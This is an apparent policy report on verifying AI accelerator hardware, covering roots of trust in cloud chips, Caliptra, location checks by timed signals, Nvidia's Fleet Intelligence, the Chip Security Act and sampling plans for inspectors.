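*Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, by Amazon engineer Wilson (2026), reports that Amazon brought in the security firm NCC Group to review Nitro's architecture in 2023, and that the firm affirmed Amazon's claims. In 2026 Amazon added software with 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof that virtual machines can't leak information to each other. Wilson also writes that nobody can log in to a Nitro server or read a customer's memory, and that Amazon's service terms include these limits on its staff.

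These are strong protections for customers. A regulator would still need evidence that a particular server runs the proved software, and Amazon would sign that evidence. The proof also doesn't cover how many chips Amazon has or what its own teams do with them.

### Microsoft's platform chips and Maia

Microsoft has published a good deal about the security chips around its accelerators. An older one, Cerberus, measures the firmware of a server, its management controller and its attached devices. Microsoft says each Cerberus chip has an identity certificate that chains to Microsoft's certificate authority. Microsoft's *Protecting Azure Infrastructure from silicon to systems* describes a newer management controller, Hydra, with a built-in root of trust. Another chip, Azure Boost, allows only servers with an approved configuration to access Azure.

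*Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025) reports that all new Azure servers in 2025 also have Microsoft's Integrated HSM. This chip protects cryptographic keys while software uses them, so a regulator shouldn't treat it as a check on an accelerator's firmware.

Much less is public about Maia itself. A diagram in *Inside Maia 100* (Xu and Ramakrishnan, 2024) includes an unexplained on-chip block labeled "Security Management". *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* (Dighe and Levin, 2026) describes the next chip's memory, network, cooling and software at length but doesn't mention a root of trust or attestation. Neither does ServeTheHome's *Microsoft's Maia 200 AI Accelerator at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), which covers a Microsoft talk on the chip.

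Microsoft distributes Maia 200's firmware through Azure's central management system, so it presumably signs the firmware as well. The chip may well have a good root of trust, but these accounts don't give an outsider any way to check its firmware. A regulator would have to ask Microsoft for a way to do that.

### Caliptra and OpenTitan

Caliptra could put a publicly documented root of trust inside such accelerators. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it in 2022 as a circuit block that any company can build into a larger chip. It gives the chip a DICE-based identity, stores hashes of the firmware the chip loads, and signs those hashes for a verifier. CHIPS Alliance calls its scope "deliberately minimalistic", partly because a small design is easier for competing companies to agree on. Caliptra doesn't count operations or establish a chip's location.

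According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases*, version 2.0 can form a complete security subsystem, recover a chip with damaged firmware, and check signatures designed to resist quantum computers. Version 2.1, from October 2025, added key management for storage drives and was the newest version listed in May 2026. CHIPS Alliance's (2026) program for an October 2026 conference included talks on version 2.2, which can also load firmware over USB.

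The Caliptra block is small. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025) gives its size as about 1.64 million logic gates, and Kelly lists 585 kilobytes of memory. At four transistors per gate and six per bit of memory, that is roughly 35 million transistors, or less than 0.05% of the number in an H100. An accelerator maker would therefore have trouble arguing that it has no room for the block.

OpenTitan is mainly a design for a separate security chip, and Google Cloud lists it among the open-source projects that Google uses in Titan. A Titan chip on the board can block bad firmware before an accelerator reads it, while Caliptra inside the accelerator measures the firmware that arrives. Someone who tampered with the wiring between them would still have to get past Caliptra's check.

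It is harder to find an accelerator that contains Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance reports "widespread adoption" in chips for cloud computing, memory and storage, but its statement doesn't name an AI accelerator. *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* (Menting, December 2025) found that no vendor had announced a specific product line with Caliptra. Nvidia still used its own design in each family of GPUs. Axiado says it has built Caliptra into a chip, but that chip manages servers. Google Cloud says Caliptra is suitable for TPUs and other processors but doesn't identify a model that has it. A regulator should therefore treat Caliptra's presence in any accelerator as unconfirmed until the maker names the chip and the version.

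### From published code to a finished chip

Anyone can read Caliptra's source code and rerun its published tests, and outside firms have formally verified parts of the design. This is much better than a closed design, but these checks cover only the published files. An auditor assessing a particular accelerator would also have to establish four things.

- The maker used a known release, and the auditor has seen every change to it.
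- The rest of the chip gives Caliptra the true hash of each piece of firmware before running it. Otherwise Caliptra could sign a false measurement.
- The factory manufactured the design that the auditor reviewed.
- The fuses in the finished chip turn on the protections, including rollback protection, and close the debug ports.

An attestation report can't prove that a chip has the circuits its maker describes, because a chip with different circuits could send the same answers if it had a certified key. A company that both designs the chip and runs the data center can also issue the certificate itself. An auditor can check the updatable firmware by compiling it from source and comparing its hash with the one in the report. Checking the circuits requires a laboratory to take apart randomly chosen chips and compare them with the maker's confidential design files.

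An official certification program could make the first and last checks routine, but CHIPS Alliance's *Our Vision and Priorities for 2026* describes one only as something the group is exploring. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), the four founding companies decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, so any three can decide the outcome. That is reasonable for an engineering project, but a regulator would want certifiers who don't answer to the companies whose chips they certify.

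### When one company does every job

A cloud company that buys GPUs from Nvidia and wants to send a regulator false reports has to break the GPUs' security or persuade Nvidia to help. By helping, Nvidia would risk its reputation with all its other customers. The cloud company can also test the GPUs and complain publicly if Nvidia has misdescribed them. Their interests may overlap, but each has some ability to catch the other.

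Google could send false reports about its TPUs without defeating any of their protections, because it designs the chips, signs their firmware, keeps the identity registry, runs the machines and would write the reports. It could sign firmware that reports the wrong hashes, or certify keys that belong to no chip. In the earlier formula for the cost of an attack, both the development cost and the cost per chip would be close to zero. Better tamper resistance wouldn't change this, because Google would be using its own keys as designed.

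The company would still face human and legal obstacles to deceiving others. If several employees have to approve each signature, one of them could refuse or tell the regulator. A company that lied to customers about access to their data might also face lawsuits. A passing report from an integrated cloud is good evidence that a lone employee or a tenant hasn't altered the firmware, but weak evidence that the company's leadership is telling the truth.

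In other ways, these companies are easier to oversee than the thousands of firms that buy GPUs. The regulator can negotiate with a handful of operators, each of which should know where its chips are. Because the chips rarely change hands, smugglers have fewer chances to buy them through shell companies. Central systems record much of what the regulator would want to see. AWS says, for example, that the Nitro Controller logs every management command. Microsoft can update Maia's firmware across its whole fleet, so a cooperative company could install a license check without persuading thousands of owners.

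Renting the chips to an outside developer restores some of the missing separation. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 instances and UltraServers* describes a cluster of hundreds of thousands of Trainium2 chips for Anthropic. A regulator could compare Anthropic's account of a training run with Amazon's records of the chips it supplied. The check isn't fully independent, since Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic. It is also limited because Amazon promises not to read customers' memory, so Amazon can report the chips and hours used but can't inspect the program.

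Petrie and Aarne think that cloud providers could act as trusted intermediaries for a country's own rules. They doubt this would work for an international agreement, because there may be no company that every government would trust with such detailed access. A Chinese regulator would have little reason to accept Amazon's records about a tenant, for example, even though an American one might.

### Bringing in someone else

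A company with 100,000 accelerators could register 90,000 and secretly train a model on the other 10,000. It could also run unapproved firmware on registered chips or use software to imitate chips that don't exist. The usual remedies work against different parts of this scheme.

| Remedy | Unapproved firmware on registered chips | Software posing as a chip | 10,000 unregistered chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
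| Outside certificate authority | No help | Prevents it if someone independent watches the chips create their keys | No help |
| Shared signing | Prevents it if the boot ROM requires both signatures | No help | No help |
| Public firmware log | Exposes it if the chip reports its firmware truthfully | No help | No help |
| Independent review | May find false reporting in the code | May find weak controls at the factory | No help |
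| On-site inspection | Can find it by testing chips directly | Reveals that a chip is missing | Finds them only at sites that inspectors visit |

An outside certificate authority may soon be easier to arrange, because CHIPS Alliance expects SPDM 1.5 to include the Open Compute Project's method for installing an operator's own certificates. But a device's request for a new certificate is tied to its existing identity and measured firmware, so a company that issued false identities at the factory could use them to request outside certificates too. The independent authority therefore has to be involved when the chip first creates its key.

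Caliptra 2.1 is a possible starting point for shared signing. According to CHIPS Alliance (2025), it supports code endorsed by a chip's owner and provides a way to transfer ownership. In an integrated cloud, the maker and the owner are the same company, so requiring both to endorse the code adds little. If the regulator controlled the owner's key, the company couldn't release firmware alone, but urgent fixes could be delayed, as with a second signature on Nvidia's firmware. Having several independent approvers, any two of whom could approve a release, would reduce that risk.

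A public log is easier to adopt because the company can keep signing its own firmware. The log would work like the one proposed earlier for GPU certificates, and verifiers would reject any firmware that isn't listed. Microsoft already runs such a log for Azure, called Code Transparency Services. Outsiders should keep copies of the log, or the company could show different versions of it to different people. They also need the source code to judge what each release does.

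Independent reviewers can read that code without making it public. In 2023, Microsoft, Google and the Open Compute Project set up OCP SAFE, a program for such reviews in which approved firms examine a manufacturer's product and sign an endorsement. A regulator should choose the firm and the questions itself, and ask for a new review after major changes. NCC Group's 2023 review of Nitro, for instance, came before Amazon's new isolation software.

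The regulator can't find the unregistered chips with any of the first four remedies, so it also needs inspectors and records from other companies. Even a company that designs its own accelerators buys parts from outside suppliers. Each Maia 200 has six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, according to ServeTheHome. If the accelerators in the example had the same number, 90,000 of them would account for 540,000 stacks. If the memory makers had delivered 600,000, the unaccounted-for 60,000 would be enough for the 10,000 hidden accelerators. Some would be spares or parts that failed in production, but the company would have to show them to an inspector.

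Electricity records are less conclusive. Ten thousand Maia 200 accelerators, rated at 750 watts each, would draw 7.5 megawatts. That would stand out in an ordinary warehouse but might not in a data center that uses hundreds of megawatts.

The regulator could start with supplier records, inspections and a firmware log, because these work with chips already running. It should ask for shared signing and independently witnessed key creation while the next generation of chips is still being designed, since either may require changes to the boot ROM or the factory.

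## Testing a proposed guarantee against an existing chip

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to install software that checks where their GPUs are. The requirement covers "neoclouds", newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), the software verifies the chips' identity and location for audits by the Commerce Department. Congress is also close to requiring some kind of location check. Anyone who has to approve such a plan needs a way to test it against the chips it would cover.

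### A procedure in six steps

1. State the claim so that evidence could show it to be false. "These GPUs are in Malaysia" is too vague. "Each of these 10,000 registered GPUs was within 600 kilometers of a particular server in Singapore every day in March" is specific enough to test.
2. Name the adversary, including what they can do, what they would gain and whether they need to appear compliant.
3. List every component and party the claim relies on. For each one, ask what the regulator would see if it failed or if somebody there lied.
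4. Find what the owner can switch off, uninstall, delay or refuse to send.
5. Ask how a break would come to light, who would notice it and how long that would take.
6. Decide what someone must check outside the chip.

Step 4 deserves more attention than it usually gets, because an owner who can simply uninstall a check has no need to break it.

In the tests below, the adversary is a cloud company with 10,000 Nvidia GPUs outside the United States. It must appear compliant to keep buying from Nvidia, but it could profit by secretly sending some GPUs to a country where US rules forbid them. Its staff can rewrite any software on the servers and open the cases. In Ansari's threat tiers, it is a commercial actor, though it could hire better-equipped help.

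### A genuine chip with approved firmware

An identity test could use the claim that every GPU on the register signed a fresh challenge today. The claim relies on the device identity key, the factory that certified that key, Nvidia's revocation service and the register.

The result depends on the GPU's generation. NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*, the instructions for its new monitoring software, lists attestation only for Blackwell and newer GPUs, on servers with confidential-computing mode off. A Blackwell GPU can therefore sign a report in ordinary operation, as a regulator would want. The software also monitors Hopper GPUs, but without attestation. The H100, a Hopper GPU, can still prove its identity in confidential-computing mode. If it normally runs with the mode off, though, the owner would have to reset it twice for each check, once to turn the mode on and once to turn it off, and few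 owners would accept that every day.

The owner can also ignore the challenge, so the regulator has to investigate missing replies. Replies made with a copied key look the same as genuine ones, so only a site visit would reveal that the GPU is gone.

The firmware claim depends on all of this, as well as on the boot ROM, Nvidia's signing keys and Nvidia's reference values. The easiest way for an owner to undermine it is to keep running an old release with a known flaw. A regulator with its own list of acceptable versions would notice that. But the regulator can't remotely detect an owner who has broken the boot ROM and makes altered firmware report the approved hashes.

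An inspector could look for altered firmware by reading the flash memory on the board. But the server's driver supplies some of the firmware at each start, so the inspector would also have to capture what the server sends during a restart. Inspections need to be unannounced, because the owner could otherwise put the approved files back beforehand. Even unannounced inspections show only what the GPU loaded, since a boot report doesn't cover later computation.

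### Location needs a signature and a clock

Nothing in an Nvidia GPU measures where it is. When Nvidia first described its monitoring software in December 2025, it said its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology. Adding a GPS receiver wouldn't help much. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that satellite signals often can't get through a data center's walls and that an owner could fake them. A GPU could sign its coordinates, but they would have to come from the owner's server, so the signature wouldn't show that they were correct.

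The distance has to come from a computer outside the owner's control. In the challenge-and-reply method described earlier, it is a server at a known place, which Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls a "landmark". The landmark times the GPU's signed reply and checks the signature against the register. If the round trip took t seconds and c is the speed of light, then

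distance ≤ c × t / 2

The root of trust establishes which GPU replied, and the landmark's clock establishes how far away that GPU could be.

A landmark in Singapore could check the location of a GPU that should be in southern Malaysia. If the GPU replies within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 600 kilometers away. Part of Indonesia is also within that distance, so the reply can't prove that the GPU is in Malaysia. It does rule out China, whose nearest province, Hainan, is about 1,900 kilometers from Singapore. A reply that took 12 milliseconds would also rule out China. For export controls, the GPU therefore doesn't need to sign especially quickly, as long as there is a landmark in the region.

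A slow reply is much harder to interpret, because a 40-millisecond delay could mean that the GPU is in China or that the network is busy. The landmark should therefore send many challenges and use the fastest reply, since an owner can add delay but can't make a signal travel faster than light. For the same reason, the owner gains nothing by having a computer near the landmark forward challenges to a distant GPU. The nearby computer would help only if it held a copy of the GPU's key and could answer the challenges itself.

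CSET compared methods of checking a chip's location by how verifiable, accurate, secure and easy to repeat they are. It preferred timed challenges to other kinds of geolocation, inventory software, mail-in inspections and video inspections. The only other method it considered feasible was physical inspection, which costs more than timed challenges as the number of chips grows. CSET expected timed challenges to generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. That expectation is sensible because a slow or missing reply is a reason to visit a building but doesn't prove that anyone has smuggled a GPU.

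CSET also said that one organization should be responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. This could be the chip designer, a trusted third party or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. CSET recommended that a third party certified by BIS operate the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest.

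IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. This estimate probably excludes the cost of inspectors to follow up on leads, which may well be higher than the cost of the servers.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's new requirement relies on a free tool called Fleet Intelligence. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. Nvidia originally offered it as an optional way for customers to spot overheating, faults and idle GPUs.

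The owner installs a software agent on each server. The agent collects readings such as power use, temperature and errors, and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia says the agent also collects signed firmware measurements from each Blackwell or Vera Rubin GPU. Nvidia's attestation service compares these measurements with its own reference values and returns a pass or fail, once a day or on demand.

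Fleet Intelligence estimates location from server readings and the delay in the server's communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that the delay is between the customer's machine and Nvidia's servers, and that the accuracy is similar to that of other internet-based location methods. That accuracy may be enough to tell one country from another.

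The tool does less well at step 4 of the procedure. The owner can uninstall the agent. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* shows that a server appears in the system only after the owner enrolls it, so a GPU the owner never enrolled won't appear as missing. To find such GPUs, someone has to compare the enrolled GPUs with Nvidia's sales records.

The dashboard also contains an unmeasured location, which the customer can edit. According to NVIDIA's *Grouping and Tagging*, the customer assigns each server to a "compute zone", which represents a region or data center, and can change the zone's GPS coordinates. These coordinates are useful for managing a business, but an auditor must not mistake them for the result of a delay measurement.

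An auditor should also ask what replies to the timing messages. If the agent replies, the delay locates the server running the agent, and the GPU could be somewhere else. Nvidia's description of the signature checks doesn't mention timing. The location check would be much stronger if the GPU signed the timed reply. Nvidia also runs the whole system and sells the chips it tracks, which is the conflict of interest that CSET wanted to avoid.

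Even so, the requirement could work on companies that want to keep buying GPUs. Martin quotes an executive at a computer supplier with customers in Malaysia, who would gladly install the tool if it helped them get approved for GPUs. Nvidia also plans to keep checking customers' sites in person after delivery.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location check on advanced AI chips sent abroad. According to Newsroom America, the options in the bill are facility inspections, company attestations, and timed signals like those CSET studied. A company attestation here probably means a formal statement by the company's managers, rather than a report signed by a chip.

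These options would give a regulator very different evidence. A smuggler with a shell company will sign any statement, so the company's attestation is useful mainly for later prosecution. Inspections give much better evidence, but the version that a House committee approved in March 2026 requires them only to be "periodic". Rehman objects that an owner who knows the date can move things before the inspectors arrive, and argues for random or very short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections. The timed signals can cover every chip, with the limits already described. According to Rehman, any one of the options would satisfy the bill, and Commerce would choose which. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* instead describes companies choosing their own method, with Commerce able to require more. CSET favors that kind of flexible start, followed by a test period and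 then a decision by BIS.

The bill deals well with owners who stop replying. Commerce would have to write a rule requiring a report whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip is still in a permitted location, including when the owner doesn't reply, after a reasonable time for repairs. The bill is weaker on record-keeping, because it allows Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user but doesn't require it. Without that record, nobody can tell which replies are missing.

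The committee's version gives Commerce one year after enactment to impose the first requirement and two years to assess stronger mechanisms. Commerce would then have up to two more years to require those mechanisms if it chose. If the bill became law in December 2026, the first checks could arrive as late as December 2027 and the stronger ones as late as December 2030.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on March 26, 2026. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the chip bill to the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported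 that Scott's was the last approval needed. Congress has passed the defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act is likely to become law. However, the final text had not been released by December 4 and could still differ from the committee's version.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalled in November that Nvidia had privately called them feasible. This is one person's memory of a conversation, and Nvidia didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it. Companies can certainly count chips and admit inspectors, so the industry's objection makes sense only for timed signals. Nvidia's new requirement suggests that it considers some version of timed signals practical too. Neither Foster's account nor the new requirement shows that the measures would work against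 an owner who tries to defeat them.

### A license to operate

A licensing scheme might guarantee that a GPU stops computing within a week of its license expiring. Today's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs don't check for a license, so the guarantee fails even if no one attacks the chip. Fleet Intelligence can't enforce it either, since its agent only reads information and can't change how a GPU operates.

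The Chip Security Act wouldn't fill that gap either, because it explicitly doesn't require a kill switch. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU.

Petrie's licensing design could supply the check through a firmware update, but the owner can decline to install it. For new exports, Commerce could avoid this problem by making a license conditional on Nvidia installing the check and blocking older firmware before the GPUs leave. A rule Commerce issued in November 2026 requires companies to get an export license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. CNAS suggested something similar in 2024, starting with exports already planned to places with a high risk of diversion.

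If an owner then broke the license check, the GPU would stop requesting licenses and keep computing. A GPU in storage would not request licenses either, so the regulator could not tell the two apart from license requests alone. Electricity records might show that a building full of supposedly idle GPUs was still drawing full power, but someone would have to visit the site to check a few dozen GPUs.

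### A permitted workload

Suppose the owner claims to have trained no model with more than 10^25 operations this year. The claim fails at step 3 because it relies on a trustworthy count of operations, which current Nvidia GPUs don't provide. Fleet Intelligence records how busy each GPU is, but the readings pass through a program on the owner's server whose source code is public, so the owner could install a version that reports lower figures.

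The best evidence available now comes from outside the chip. Cloud companies already record which accelerators each customer used and for how long, for billing. Ansari rates these records as ready to use but warns that each provider's records cover only its own business. A customer can split its work among several providers, and a company that trains on its own GPUs has no billing records. In this example, the adversary is the cloud company itself, so it would also be the one keeping the records.

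Electricity meters can help expose large lies about GPU use. If 10,000 GPUs each draw 1 kilowatt when fully busy, they draw 10 megawatts in total, and a utility bill near that level would contradict a claim that most of them were idle. Smaller jobs are hard to detect in the total. Ansari cites the language model BLOOM, whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, or 1.5% of the 10 megawatts. Ansari also rates 20 governance mechanisms by readiness and finds that those an international treaty would need most, including counting operations on the chip, are among the least mature.

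### How many GPUs an inspector has to see

Each of these tests ends with a visit to a data center, and no regulator has the time to examine every GPU. At an assumed 20 minutes each, examining 10,000 GPUs would take about 3,300 hours, while examining a random sample would take far less.

Suppose the owner has altered or removed K of the N GPUs on the register. If the inspector picks n at random, the chance of missing all K is

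P_miss = C(N−K, n) / C(N, n) ≈ (1 − K/N)^n

With 1% of the GPUs altered, the approximate formula gives 0.99^n, which falls below 5% at n = 299. The exact formula gives 294, because the inspector never picks the same GPU twice. So examining about 300 of the 10,000 GPUs, which takes roughly 100 hours, gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 100 altered ones. The inspector would find three on average, and even one is a reason to check the rest. The inspector needs a sample of only 59 if the owner has altered 500 GPUs, but about 2,600 if the owner has altered ten.

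The inspector has to sample individual GPUs rather than whole servers. With eight GPUs in each server, picking 294 individual GPUs means opening about 265 servers. An inspector who instead opened 37 servers and examined all 296 GPUs in them would have a 68% chance of missing all 100 altered GPUs if the owner had concentrated them in 13 servers. If the inspector would fail to recognize half of the altered GPUs, the sample has to grow to nearly 600.

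The inspector should choose GPUs from the register and ask to see them, because a sample drawn from the racks can't include a missing GPU. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting that suggests one Singaporean cloud provider had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centers than it had imported from Nvidia. An inspector who examined only the chips on site might have found nothing wrong.

Signed replies and physical samples reveal different kinds of cheating. In each row of the table, the inspector examines 294 GPUs picked from the register.

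| What the owner has done | Signed, timed replies | Physical sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sent 100 GPUs abroad | All 100 fall silent or reply too slowly | 95% chance of finding one missing |
| Sent 100 abroad and kept copies of their keys | Nothing unusual | 95% chance of finding one missing |
| Run old firmware on 100 | All 100 report the old version | 95% chance, if the inspector reads the firmware |
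| Altered 100 so that they sign false reports | Nothing unusual | 95% chance, if the inspector can recognize the change |
| Sent ten abroad | All ten fall silent or reply too slowly | 26% chance of finding one missing |
| Bought 100 that aren't on the register | Nothing unusual | Nothing, unless the inspector also searches the site |

The replies cover every GPU every day, so they are much better than the sample at catching a small number of missing GPUs. Without them, an owner could send ten GPUs abroad and have a good chance of escaping notice. The replies force a cheating owner to copy keys or break the root of trust, and the sample makes those harder attacks risky.

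Using the two together also helps the inspector decide which GPUs to check. Suppose 9,800 GPUs reply correctly and 200 don't. The inspector should ask to see all 200, or for proof of where they are, and also inspect 294 chosen at random from the 9,800. Checking all 494 would take about 165 hours of work.

The inspector can also use the visit to check whether someone has copied a GPU's key. While a sampled GPU is disconnected, the regulator sends it a challenge over the network as usual. If a valid reply arrives, somebody has a copy of the key. Getting no reply is weaker evidence that the key hasn't been copied, because a careful owner would stop using the copy during the visit.

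### Results for Hopper and Blackwell

The table applies to GPUs whose owner may want the claim to be false. "New silicon" means circuits that Nvidia can add only to future designs.

| Claim | Works now | A firmware update could add | Needs new silicon | Needs inspection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine, registered chip | Signed identity, on Blackwell in ordinary operation and on Hopper in confidential-computing mode | Possibly a signed identity on Hopper in ordinary operation | Stronger protection of the key against laboratory attacks | Whether the registered GPU is really there |
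| Approved firmware | Nvidia's signature checks, and reports compared with Nvidia's reference values | A second signature from the regulator, and a higher minimum version | A corrected boot ROM, if someone finds a flaw in it | What sampled GPUs actually load at a restart |
| Location | A rough check by network delay, if the owner installs the software | A short signed reply for timing | A dedicated timing circuit, if firmware replies are too slow or irregular | GPUs that reply late or not at all |
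| License | Nothing | A license check at each start | A check that withstands physical attack | GPUs that never received the update |
| Permitted workload | Nothing on the chip | Possibly a signed daily count of operations | A protected counter or a guarantee processor | Billing and electricity records, and a search for unregistered GPUs |
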